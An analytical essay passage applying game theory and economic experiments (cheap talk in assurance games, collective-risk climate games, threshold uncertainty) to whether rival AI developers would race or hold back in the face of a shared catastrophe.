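In the best-known experiment, reported in *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of players choose between a risky cooperative option and a safe one. The cooperative option yielded 1,000 if both players chose it (R) and 0 if only one did (S), while the safe option yielded 800 whatever the other player chose (T = P). In some sessions, one or both players first made a free, non-binding announcement of what they intended to do. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the better equilibrium 0% of the time without announcements, 53% when one player made one and 90% when both did. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) attributes this to reassurance, since each announcement makes the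 other player less uncertain. But players who intended to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone, because they got 800 whatever the other player did.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, supplied that reason by setting T at 900 and P at 700. Both players spoke, and they announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time. Without talk, they made it 19% of the time. Pairs who talked reached the better equilibrium in only 19% of cases, against 70% when Clark and colleagues reran the Cooper game.

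*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reported much more cooperation under Aumann's condition. Charness recruited 252 people, nearly all of them students, at a university in Barcelona. In the sessions with talk, one player in each pair sent a written note stating an intended choice. The pairs changed at random over ten rounds. Charness also tested Clark's payoffs with a single sender and ran a prisoner's dilemma as a control. The table shows how often both players in a pair cooperated in these experiments.

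| R, T, P, S | No talk | One speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 800, 800, 0 | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| 1,000, 900, 700, 0 | – | 84% | 19% |
| 90, 80, 70 and 50, 10 or 0 | 16% | 86% | – |
| 90, 120, 70, 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | – | 2% | – |

In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 notes promised cooperation, but only seven of those senders kept their word. Feeling bound by what they had written therefore does not fully explain why communication helped people cooperate in the assurance games.

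Nobody has fully explained the difference between 84% and 19% in the second row. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that participants may take a written note more seriously than a computer message, or that the groups of participants had different expectations of each other. Another experiment that Ellingsen and Östling review also found one speaker better than two, by 52% to 34%, whereas Cooper and colleagues found the reverse. In weakest-link games with many players, by contrast, groups seem to need messages from everyone to everyone.

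Timing also mattered, since pairs reached the better equilibrium only 38% of the time when senders had to choose before writing their notes and receivers knew this. Groups varied widely, with players in one group of six cooperating in only 3 of 46 choices after a promise of cooperation and players in another cooperating in all 60. A government that promises restraint when it may already have a secret project is in much the same position as a sender who has already chosen.

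Agranov's *Communication in Games* reviews later experiments and finds that talk has much less effect in a stag hunt when only one player gains from the better equilibrium. In a Chicken experiment, one-way messages raised coordination only from 48% to 53%. Restricted messages also do little in prisoner's dilemmas, but free conversation, especially face to face, increases cooperation. An AI leader and a follower might gain very unequally from a slowdown, so talk might help them less than it helped Charness's students, who had equal payoffs and earned about ten dollars each.

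## Does a shared catastrophe remove the incentive to race?

Developers are in an assurance game only if each would rather join its rival in holding back than win by racing. In the models above, this preference appears once the shared catastrophe is bad enough. In other models, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, so developers would keep racing even if a failure killed everyone. The two groups of models use similar payoffs but different assumptions about whether a developer that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely.

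### When the loss outweighs the head start

Abraham and colleagues model two countries, exactly one of which will reach AGI first. Each chooses a normal pace (restraint) or an accelerated one (racing), which takes resources away from reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either races, both also lose c, even if the careful country gets there first. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one races, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. The payoffs are

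- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

A country that races alone raises the expected value of its prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also loses c. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium when c is larger than this gain, even if c is smaller than A − B, the whole advantage of being first.

In the earlier example, A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3, so racing alone adds 20 to a country's expected prize. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and an assurance game if c is 25. To hold back, each country needs a confidence of 20/c that the other will too, which is 80% when c is 25 and 20% when c is 100. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint possible and also easier to reach.

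Profits earned before AGI arrives can restore the incentive to race. Suppose each country must keep to one pace until AGI arrives, and that each round without AGI has the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. A country that races alone then earns 2 more in each of those rounds than it would if both held back. If c is 30, it loses a net 10 in the round when AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is above about 17%. If the chance is lower, AGI is expected late enough that the extra profits from racing outweigh the eventual loss.

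### A cautious state that can still win

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it builds, and a state that pauses has none. Racing improves a state's chances of winning, but a state that pauses may still beat a racing rival and build superintelligence safely.

Four variables determine the result: the winner's advantage W, the cost C of losing control, the capability gap Δ between the leader and the laggard, and technological uncertainty σ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But one state always wins in their formula, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. When σ is high, cutting corners does less to improve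 a state's chances of winning.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time. The formulas give these payoffs:

| C | R | T | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Assurance game, 79% confidence needed |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Assurance game, 20% confidence needed |
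| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations "worlds". When C is below about 1.6, the states are in Preemption, where mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust, the assurance game. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause.

In Safe Harmony, the loss from catastrophe deters a state from racing even when its rival is racing. A state that pauses still wins 18% of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. But it also gives up much of its chance of winning, so this small reduction in risk justifies pausing only when C is very large.

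A lead can produce the fourth world, Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has little other hope of winning. The next table shows the range of C for each world, still with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
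| 0.1 | 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | – | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |

A small lead makes Preemption more likely, because the laggard would probably lose if both sides paused. With a lead of 0.2, Trust disappears. If C is 2, the laggard races even when certain that the leader will pause, so reassurance cannot help and only a change in the laggard's payoffs could.

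The 15% risk is based on surveys with differing results. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of permanently losing control. If racing carries a 5% risk instead, evenly matched states leave Preemption when C passes 2.9. The threshold rises only modestly because the model assumes that a state taking less risk gains less speed. If racing kept its full speed advantage at a 5% risk, C would have to exceed 6.8.

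The model also assumes, optimistically, that a mutual pause always ends with one of the states building superintelligence safely. If a pausing state still ran a 5% risk, C would have to exceed 2.0, rather than 1.6, for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium.

### How the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan starts with a race that is already under way. A developer must decide whether to deploy AGI now or let its rival deploy first. If the winner takes everything, its payoffs are

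- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D.

Here π is the probability that the AI is safe, V is what safe AGI is worth to the winner, D is each developer's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deploying. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves πV − I. D cancels because a failure by either developer hurts both equally.

Suppose π = 0.85, V = 1, I = 0.1 and D = 10. Deploying first is worth −0.75 and letting the rival deploy is worth −1.5, so the developer deploys even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 100, the payoffs fall to −14.25 and −15, and deploying is still better by 0.75.

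A developer has a reason to deploy before its rival once V exceeds I/π, or 0.12 in this example, but deploying breaks even only when V reaches 1.88. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", the developer deploys at an expected loss. With D = 100, the upper limit rises to 17.8 and the lower one does not change, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar above their critical market size, where firms race for an AGI with negative expected value.

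Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not launch a first strike keeps the peace, for a payoff of about zero, and so avoids D. With the figures above, it would strike only if V exceeded 1.88, or 17.8 if D were 100. The prospect of retaliation deters both sides from striking. An AI developer has no such protection, because its rival may deploy even if the developer waits.

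The result also depends on how much the loser gets. If the loser kept 40% of the value of safe AGI, the point at which developers start to pre-empt each other would rise from 0.12 to 0.59. With an equal split, neither would gain by going first, which is why Tan proposes sharing the prize as well as making developers liable for unsafe deployment. *Against racing to AGI* disputes Tan's winner-takes-all premise, arguing that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

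### What changes if the rival may wait

In two of the models where a large enough loss from catastrophe makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, that loss also cancels out when the rival is certain to race. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, c appears in both P and S, so it drops out when a country compares them. The loss drops out of the same comparison in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In both models, the loss deters racing only by making T worse than R. It does not cancel out in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that pauses may still beat a racing rival and win safely.

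Tan's comparison does not include a payoff for both players waiting. He explains that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, whereas his players assume by default that their opponent will accelerate. He leaves the value of waiting to future research.

None of these papers makes the following calculation, which connects the two results. Suppose a developer can deploy now or wait. If it waits, its rival deploys with probability q (earlier, q was the probability that the rival held back). Whichever developer deploys, the chance of catastrophe is d and the cost to each is D. A safe win is worth V, a safe loss L, and mutual waiting H. The expected payoffs are

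- deploying: (1 − d)V − dD
- waiting: q[(1 − d)L − dD] + (1 − q)H.

Deploying is therefore better than waiting by

(1 − d)(V − qL) − (1 − q)(dD + H).

If q = 1, the last term is zero, so D drops out, as in Tan's model. If q is below 1, D counts against deploying, because waiting may avoid the catastrophe.

With d = 0.15, V = 1, L = 0, H = 0.5 and D = 10, waiting pays only if q is below 0.575. The limit depends on D:

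| D | Waiting pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never pays |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.575 |
| 100 | 0.945 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 |

On these assumptions, no loss, however large, deters a developer that is certain its rival will go ahead. But when D is 100, a 6% chance that the rival will wait is enough to make waiting worthwhile. When the catastrophe is very bad, Tan's result therefore holds only if the developer is almost certain that its rival will go ahead.

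Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that made developers fear a larger one, would not slow the race. In this calculation, this holds only if q = 1. If the warning shot raised D from 10 to 100, a developer that estimated q at 0.8 would switch from deploying to waiting.

With several rivals, q is the chance that at least one of them deploys, so it rises towards 1 as their number grows. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of deploying, q is 0.1 with one rival, 0.57 with eight and 0.61 with nine. When D = 10, adding the ninth rival makes waiting a mistake, even though each rival will probably hold back.

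### Restraint that rivals can see

So far q has been a fixed guess, but a rival may decide what to do after seeing whether the developer stops. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Only progress at the frontier creates risk, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

When the firms are level and one stops, the other weighs how much continuing would raise its profits against the added risk of disaster. If another month's progress would raise its profits by 3% but carries a 4% risk of disaster, it does better to stop too. Once the risk exceeds the gain, a firm that stops in full view of its rival can expect the rival to follow, so q in the calculation above falls to zero. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with immediate detection, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point where the risk outweighs the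 gain.

In this version of the model, detection takes time and each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With medium trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can make things worse at medium trust, because each firm may prefer to keep going until it sees the other stop. Even faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile again.

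Real developers can also pause and restart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this and finds that firms race when the hazard is low, may either race or hold back when it is intermediate, and hold back when it is high. These outcomes follow the same order as Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

If every developer's systems add to the danger, one developer's restraint can reduce it even if rivals carry on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies on this assumption. Each company counts only the risk that its own speed adds, so the prospect of a shared catastrophe only partly deters it from racing. In an illustrative scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If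 all three follow the same rule on research spending, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4%. A company that adopts the slower pace alone reduces the risk much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. The forum essay's author similarly told a reader that mutual restraint may become the only equilibrium if a loser's AI can also cause a disaster and the risk is high enough.

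### The developer that thinks itself safer

The calculation above assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. A developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's will reject this assumption. In 2022, Grace described the resulting strategy, in which a developer that fears someone will build a machine that destroys humanity builds one that takes control earlier without destroying humanity.

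Let d be the developer's estimate of its own risk and r its estimate of the rival's. When the developer compares deploying with waiting, the terms containing D now add up to (qr − d)D. If q = 1, the developer gains (r − d)D by deploying first. Tan derives the same quantity and calls it the "saviour premium". If the developer estimates its own risk at 15% and its rival's at 25%, the premium is 1 when D = 10 and 10 when D = 100, so a worse catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to race.

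A larger D can favour deploying even when the developer is unsure what its rival will do. With these estimates, it does so whenever q is above 0.6 (0.15 divided by 0.25). If the other payoffs are as before, waiting is better only if q is below 0.38 when D = 10 and below 0.57 when D = 100. This threshold never exceeds 0.6, however large D becomes, whereas with equal risks it approaches 1.

The argument has two weak points. Racing may raise the developer's own risk, and a rise from 15% to 25% would eliminate the premium. The argument also depends on the first AI stopping the rival from deploying a dangerous one later. Otherwise, the developer's risk is added to the rival's instead of replacing it.

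A developer that thought itself the more dangerous of the two would, by contrast, have a reason to hold back. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 25% from its own deployment and 15% from its rival's, with D = 10, it would let the rival deploy even if q were 1. Developers rarely see themselves like this. Tan cites Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to rivals whose AI he considered misaligned. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right, and each then has a reason to deploy first. If each also expects the other to go ahead, a warning shot that raised their estimates of D would give both a stronger reason to race.

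## The threshold public-goods game with a known threshold

In an ordinary public-goods game, which *Cooperation without punishment* describes as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, a player always does better by free riding. With a threshold, contributing can be the better choice, as in the earlier example of four developers, because one player's contribution can decide whether the whole group avoids a loss. Researchers call a threshold public-goods game a collective-risk social dilemma when each member risks losing whatever it has kept if the group misses the target.

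### Six players and a €120 target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced this game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They formed 30 groups of six students and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid a nonrefundable €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, without talking to the others. If a group's payments reached €120, its members took home whatever they had left. If not, they all lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

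A fair share was €20, or €2 a round. The table gives each player's payoffs if all six paid that much and if nobody paid, the most a self-interested player would pay to reach the target, and the results.

| Chance of loss | All pay €20 | Nobody pays (expected) | Most worth paying | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €36 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €4 | 0 of 10 |

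At 10% risk, players had no financial reason to reach the target. At 50%, paying a fair share and paying nothing were worth the same on average, though a cautious player would prefer the certain €20. The failures at 90% are puzzling, because each player would have been €16 better off on average if the group had reached the target than if nobody had paid.

The five groups that failed had paid in €112.80 on average, or €18.80 per player. Each player had €21.20 left and a 10% chance of keeping it, which is worth €2.12. If each had paid another €1.20, they would all have kept €20 for certain. If nobody had paid anything, each could have expected €4. Just missing the target is the worst result, because players bear nearly the full cost of success without reducing the risk at all. Developers who slowed down a great deal, but not quite enough, would be in the same position.

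### Who pays

Suppose everyone pays at the same time, in one round instead of ten. At 90% risk, a player who pays nothing and lets the group fail expects to keep €4, so would pay up to €36 to complete the target. Any set of payments that adds up to exactly €120 is an equilibrium, provided nobody pays more than €36. All six might pay €20, or four might pay €30 while two pay nothing. The four would then keep €10 each and the other two €40, but none of the four would gain by paying less.

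It is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing, because no player can supply €120 alone. At 50% risk, the players can reach the target in equilibrium only by paying equal shares, since nobody would pay more than €20. At 10% risk, the six players would pay at most €24 in total, which is too little to reach the target.

When the risk is high, players agree on the target but not on how much each should contribute. *The tragedy of the commons in a multi-population complementarity game* (2010) models players who each hope to contribute little. By chance, some discover that they can give less and force the others to give more.

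Milinski and Innocenti found a similar pattern when they repeated the 90% game in pounds with 30 groups at the University of Nottingham in 2023 (*Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*). They call players who paid less than £20 in total "extortioners" and the rest "fair players". Average payments stayed below the fair share until round 8, and fair players often made up the shortfall late in the game. They earned more by covering for the extortioners than by letting the group fail. When the shortfall grew too large to cover, the extortioners lost their money along with everyone else.

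Another 60 groups also faced smaller losses along the way if they fell behind schedule. In half of these groups, each loss was £1 per player, while in the other half the losses rose from £1 to £16. Players paid more before some of these events and then cut back. The groups reached the final target about as often as those that faced no early losses. This gives some support to Tan's view that a warning shot would not slow an AI race, although the players knew the final danger from the start and so had less to learn from a small disaster.

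In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) gave players unequal endowments and found that the poorer ones contributed more than their share.

### When a treaty enforces itself

Half the groups at 90% risk failed, and Barrett thinks this was mainly because they could not talk to each other or agree on who would pay. He argues that a treaty could have solved the problem without outside enforcement.

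Suppose all six players sign a treaty to pay €20 each, and one then withdraws. The other five can cut their joint payment to €84, or €16.80 each, leaving the outsider to choose between paying the missing €36 and letting the group fail. If the outsider pays, it keeps €4 and the others keep €23.20 each. It would have kept €20 by staying in the treaty, so it has no reason to leave.

This threat depends on who can commit first. Barrett assumes that the five can bind themselves before the outsider acts, and defends this by citing the rule of international law that treaties bind their parties. The outsider's incentive to give in is also very weak, since it expects €4 whether it pays or not. The Nottingham players had no treaty, and among them the extortioners held out and the fair players gave in.

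The evidence on communication is more favourable to Barrett. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) had 351 students in Kunming, China, play a similar game with a 50% risk. In about half the groups, players could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds to share how they felt and what they expected.

| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
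|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Each figure comes from only eight to eleven groups, so the improvement for groups of eleven is about one extra success. Among the groups that failed, those that could not communicate tended to give up, while those that could kept paying and finished just short, which cost them more. In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, groups that could communicate and knew the threshold did better still.

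Even a known threshold does not always make a treaty self-enforcing. In Barrett's full model, cutting emissions slows gradual warming as well as preventing a catastrophe. In one example, 20 identical countries must together cut emissions by 600 units to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each country X. Every unit cut is worth 1 to each country, and a country that cuts q units bears a cost of q²/2.

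If each country cuts 30 units, it gets 600 in benefits and pays 450, for a payoff of 150. A country that cheats would cut only 1 unit, because further cuts would cost it more than they returned. Cheating would give it 570.5 − X, so a country complies only if X is at least 420.5. But the countries as a group do better by avoiding the catastrophe whenever X is at least 50.

If X is below 50, preventing the catastrophe costs more than it is worth. Between 50 and 420.5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because all of them want the catastrophe avoided but each would gain by cheating. In this example, no self-enforcing treaty can prevent the catastrophe in that range. Above 420.5, countries only need to coordinate, and a treaty with full participation can hold.

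The middle range exists because most of the benefit from slowing gradual warming goes to other countries. If cuts only prevented the catastrophe, both limits would be 450 and the range would disappear. Restraint in AI could also have wider benefits, such as fewer accidents and more time for workers to adapt. A catastrophe might then be bad enough to make a joint slowdown worthwhile but not to keep each developer from cheating.

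Governments can sometimes change the incentives. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

### How contributing spreads

In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) model a population in which people copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating their best response as Barrett's countries do. They play in random groups of N. Each person either contributes a fraction c of their endowment or gives nothing, and if a group has fewer than M contributors, then with probability r its members lose what they have.

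Barrett finds an equilibrium in which the group succeeds, because a player whose contribution is needed to reach the target loses by withdrawing it whenever the risk r exceeds the cost c. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players would defect if they played only once, because defectors always earn more than contributors in the same group. But that compares different players, whereas an equilibrium depends on what each player would gain by switching.

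In the copying model, contributing spreads when the chance that one more contribution will complete the target is greater than c/r. If x is the share of the population that contributes, groups of six that need three contributors meet this condition when

10x²(1 − x)³ > c/r.

The left side is small when x is near 0, because too few others contribute, and when x is near 1, because the group will succeed anyway. With c = 0.1, the formula gives these results for a large population:

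| Risk (r) | Share needed for contributing to spread | Share at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | – | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 100% | 12% | 74% |

If the risk is below about 29%, contributing dies out no matter how many people contribute at first. Higher risk makes contributing easier to establish and more common once established. It never becomes universal, because somebody can always free-ride once enough others contribute.

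In small populations, random mistakes can produce enough contributors for cooperation to take hold. With 50 people and a high risk, contributors are usually in the majority, whatever their initial share. But *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets risk, cost and the level of cooperation affect one another, and finds that universal free riding is always a possible outcome. Whether it occurs depends on the initial level of cooperation, the cost and the risk.

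Large groups do worse because one person's contribution is less likely to decide whether the group reaches its target. If each of the others has an even chance of contributing, one person's contribution is decisive 31% of the time in a group of six that needs three contributors. In a group of 48 that needs 24, it is decisive only 11% of the time. Santos and Pacheco conclude that several local climate agreements may work better than a single world summit.

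In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) apply a similar model to researchers deciding whether to follow ethical guidelines for AI. They too find that cooperation does best when groups are small, costs are low and perceived risk is high, and they recommend agreements within individual laboratories or professional bodies.

In both models, however, each group has its own threshold and suffers only from its own failure. That assumption may fit a laboratory's rules on privacy or fairness, but no laboratory can protect itself from a catastrophe that starts in another one. Splitting frontier developers into smaller groups would not help if the danger depended on all of them together. In these models, the small number of frontier developers is an advantage, because each one's restraint is more likely to be decisive.

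### Students, small stakes and no real catastrophe

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies, 67 of which used threshold games. It reports that groups often approach the target but fail to reach it, so the near misses in the 2008 experiment were not peculiar to that experiment. But 92 of the studies used only students, and 21 included people with a particular connection to the problem, such as climate policy-makers or members of affected communities.

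Students in several countries have behaved similarly in these games, but we can't infer from this how a chief executive or a president would play. A better reason to apply the results to leaders is that the games test incentives leaders also face. Martin and colleagues think threshold games fit treaty negotiations well but are more doubtful about applying them to everyday choices such as travel and diet. Yet they also cite two studies in which people's cooperation in economic games poorly predicted whether they would donate carbon credits.

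In *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games* (Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2024), adults who had earned their endowment cooperated more than those who had been given it. Half of the 288 participants earned the money, about €8, by counting zeros in a grid. The result goes against a related worry, that people are generous with money they have just been given.

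Mokos and colleagues also tested the effect of competition. In half the groups, if the players missed the target, the two with the most money left kept 90% of it, the next two kept 50% and the last two kept 10%. A player who paid nothing could keep 90% even if the group failed, and so had almost no financial reason to help. The competitive groups reached the target somewhat less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 6 of their 144 players paid nothing throughout, the same number as in the groups without competition. Habits of fairness may explain why so few players paid nothing, and companies under pressure from investors may not share those habits.

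No experiment can threaten its participants with extinction. In the 2008 game, the most a player could lose was €40, twice the fair share. Extinction would be far worse for a developer than any slowdown, so the experiments may underestimate what developers would give up to prevent it.

For the same reason, a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is not in the same position as the groups that faced a 10% risk in 2008. If nobody paid, each player in those groups had an expected loss of €4, compared with a fair share of €20. If each had stood to lose €200 or more, a fair share would have been worth paying even at 10%. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, cooperation likewise depends on the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Both are perceived values, however, so a developer that does not believe in the danger has no more reason to hold back than if there were none.

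## Uncertainty about where the threshold lies

Developers might all believe that a catastrophe is possible without knowing how much restraint would prevent it (threshold uncertainty) or how bad it would be (impact uncertainty). Barrett's theory predicts that threshold uncertainty destroys a self-enforcing agreement, while impact uncertainty does little harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested both predictions in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*.

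### Cheap and expensive chips

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each had €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for a joint project. Ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip that anyone in the group bought. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost a further sum, taken from a separate €20 if necessary. The instructions did not mention climate change.

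After five practice rounds in changing groups, the students played once for real. Each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's announcements, all ten chose their contributions at the same time.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. If each player bought 15 chips, each ended with €12.50, not counting the separate €20. If nobody bought any, each lost €4. In the other versions, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. All values in a range were equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked one at the end.

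| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, only two of 20 groups failed, each because one member gave far less than promised. When they did not know it, 16 of 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of success. The other four had a 7% to 20% chance, and all four failed when the wheel was spun.

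Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged more than players who knew it, but contributed about half as much. Only about a third of them proposed 200 chips, the one target that would have removed all risk. In a questionnaire, players explained that a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to encourage the others.

The players' average guess at the threshold was close to 150, the true average, so misjudgement does not explain the collapse. In earlier experiments on shared resources, by contrast, people who were unsure of a resource's size tended to overestimate it and take too much. Most players in this experiment disliked risk, but those who did contributed no more than the rest.

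### Why the last chip matters

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine players have bought all 20 of their chips, and the tenth has bought 19. The last chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, for a net cost of €0.95. Because the threshold has a hundred equally likely positions, buying the chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15, so the player does better to keep the euro.

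The same is true of every expensive chip. If the other nine players buy all their chips, the tenth can expect €10 by doing the same and €18 by buying only the cheap ones. But if everyone buys only cheap chips, the group's total is only 100, which does not reduce the risk. Each cheap chip then costs €0.10 and returns €0.05, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The group would gain from every chip, since even the last one costs the player who contributes it €1 but is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in total. Full cooperation would leave each player with €10, compared with a loss of €4 if nobody contributed. But each player decides only whether to add a little more to what the others give.

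A known threshold raises the value of the chip that reaches it. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, one more saves its buyer the whole €15.

The general rule needs four quantities:

- X is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe (€15).
- cB is the cost of an expensive chip (€1).
- b is the benefit that each chip brings to every player, including its buyer (€0.05).
- w is the width of the range, from the lowest possible threshold to the highest.

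One more chip within the range lowers the risk by 1/w, which is worth X/w to its buyer. The net cost is cB − b. Buying the chip therefore pays if X/w is at least cB − b, or

w ≤ X/(cB − b) = 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips.

If the range is narrower than this width, contributing enough to reach the highest possible threshold is an equilibrium for the group. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, so players still have to coordinate. If the range is wider, contributing nothing is the only equilibrium. The cost of the expensive chips determines this width because the group cannot get beyond 100 without them, and because a player would drop them first.

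A worse catastrophe moves the line outwards. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the line would have been at 100 chips, and full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. The line also moves outwards if players give up less by showing restraint.

The formula does not include the number of players, so the line stays at the same number of chips and is a smaller share of the threshold in a larger group. A range of 15.8 chips is about 11% of the average threshold of 150 with ten players, but would be about 26% of a threshold of 60 with four. A few frontier developers could therefore tolerate proportionally more uncertainty than a large group of countries with the same costs and losses.

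### A test on both sides of the line

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges for the threshold, all centred on 150 chips. They took the results for the narrowest and widest ranges from the 2012 experiment and recruited another 300 students for the three in between. In the table, an expensive chip is worth buying if its value to the buyer is more than €0.95.

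| Possible thresholds | Width | Value of one more chip | Average total | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.50 | 154 | 4 for certain, 6 with a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.75 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.50 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.15 | 77 | None (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

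Cooperation broke down when the width rose from 10 to 20, as the theory predicts. Players in both versions pledged 15.1 chips on average, but they then gave 15.4 with a width of 10 and 11.7 with a width of 20. The most generous group in the wider version contributed 139 chips, still below the lowest possible threshold.

The four complete successes at a width of 10 are impressive because the players had no obvious way to share the burden. A group needed 155 chips to be safe, or 15.5 each. Nobody could buy half a chip, so some players had to give more than others, with no rule for deciding who.

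Players trusted each other less when they had less incentive to keep their pledges. When asked whether they had trusted the others to keep their pledges, 47% of players answered "very much" at widths of 0 and 10, 27% at a width of 20, and 10% at a width of 100. Players at a width of 20 were the most likely to feel betrayed. Those at a width of 100 felt betrayed less often, perhaps because they had expected little from the others.

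Barrett and Dannenberg tested no uncertainty range between 10 and 20 chips wide, so their results would fit a dividing line at 12 or 18 as well as one at 15.8. Small changes in uncertainty near the line greatly affected whether groups succeeded, but contributions declined gradually as uncertainty increased beyond it. The theory predicts that they should drop to zero at once.

### When even the odds are unknown

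These players at least knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but nobody can give AI developers such odds. Economists call uncertainty with unknown probabilities "ambiguity", and many experiments have found that people dislike it.

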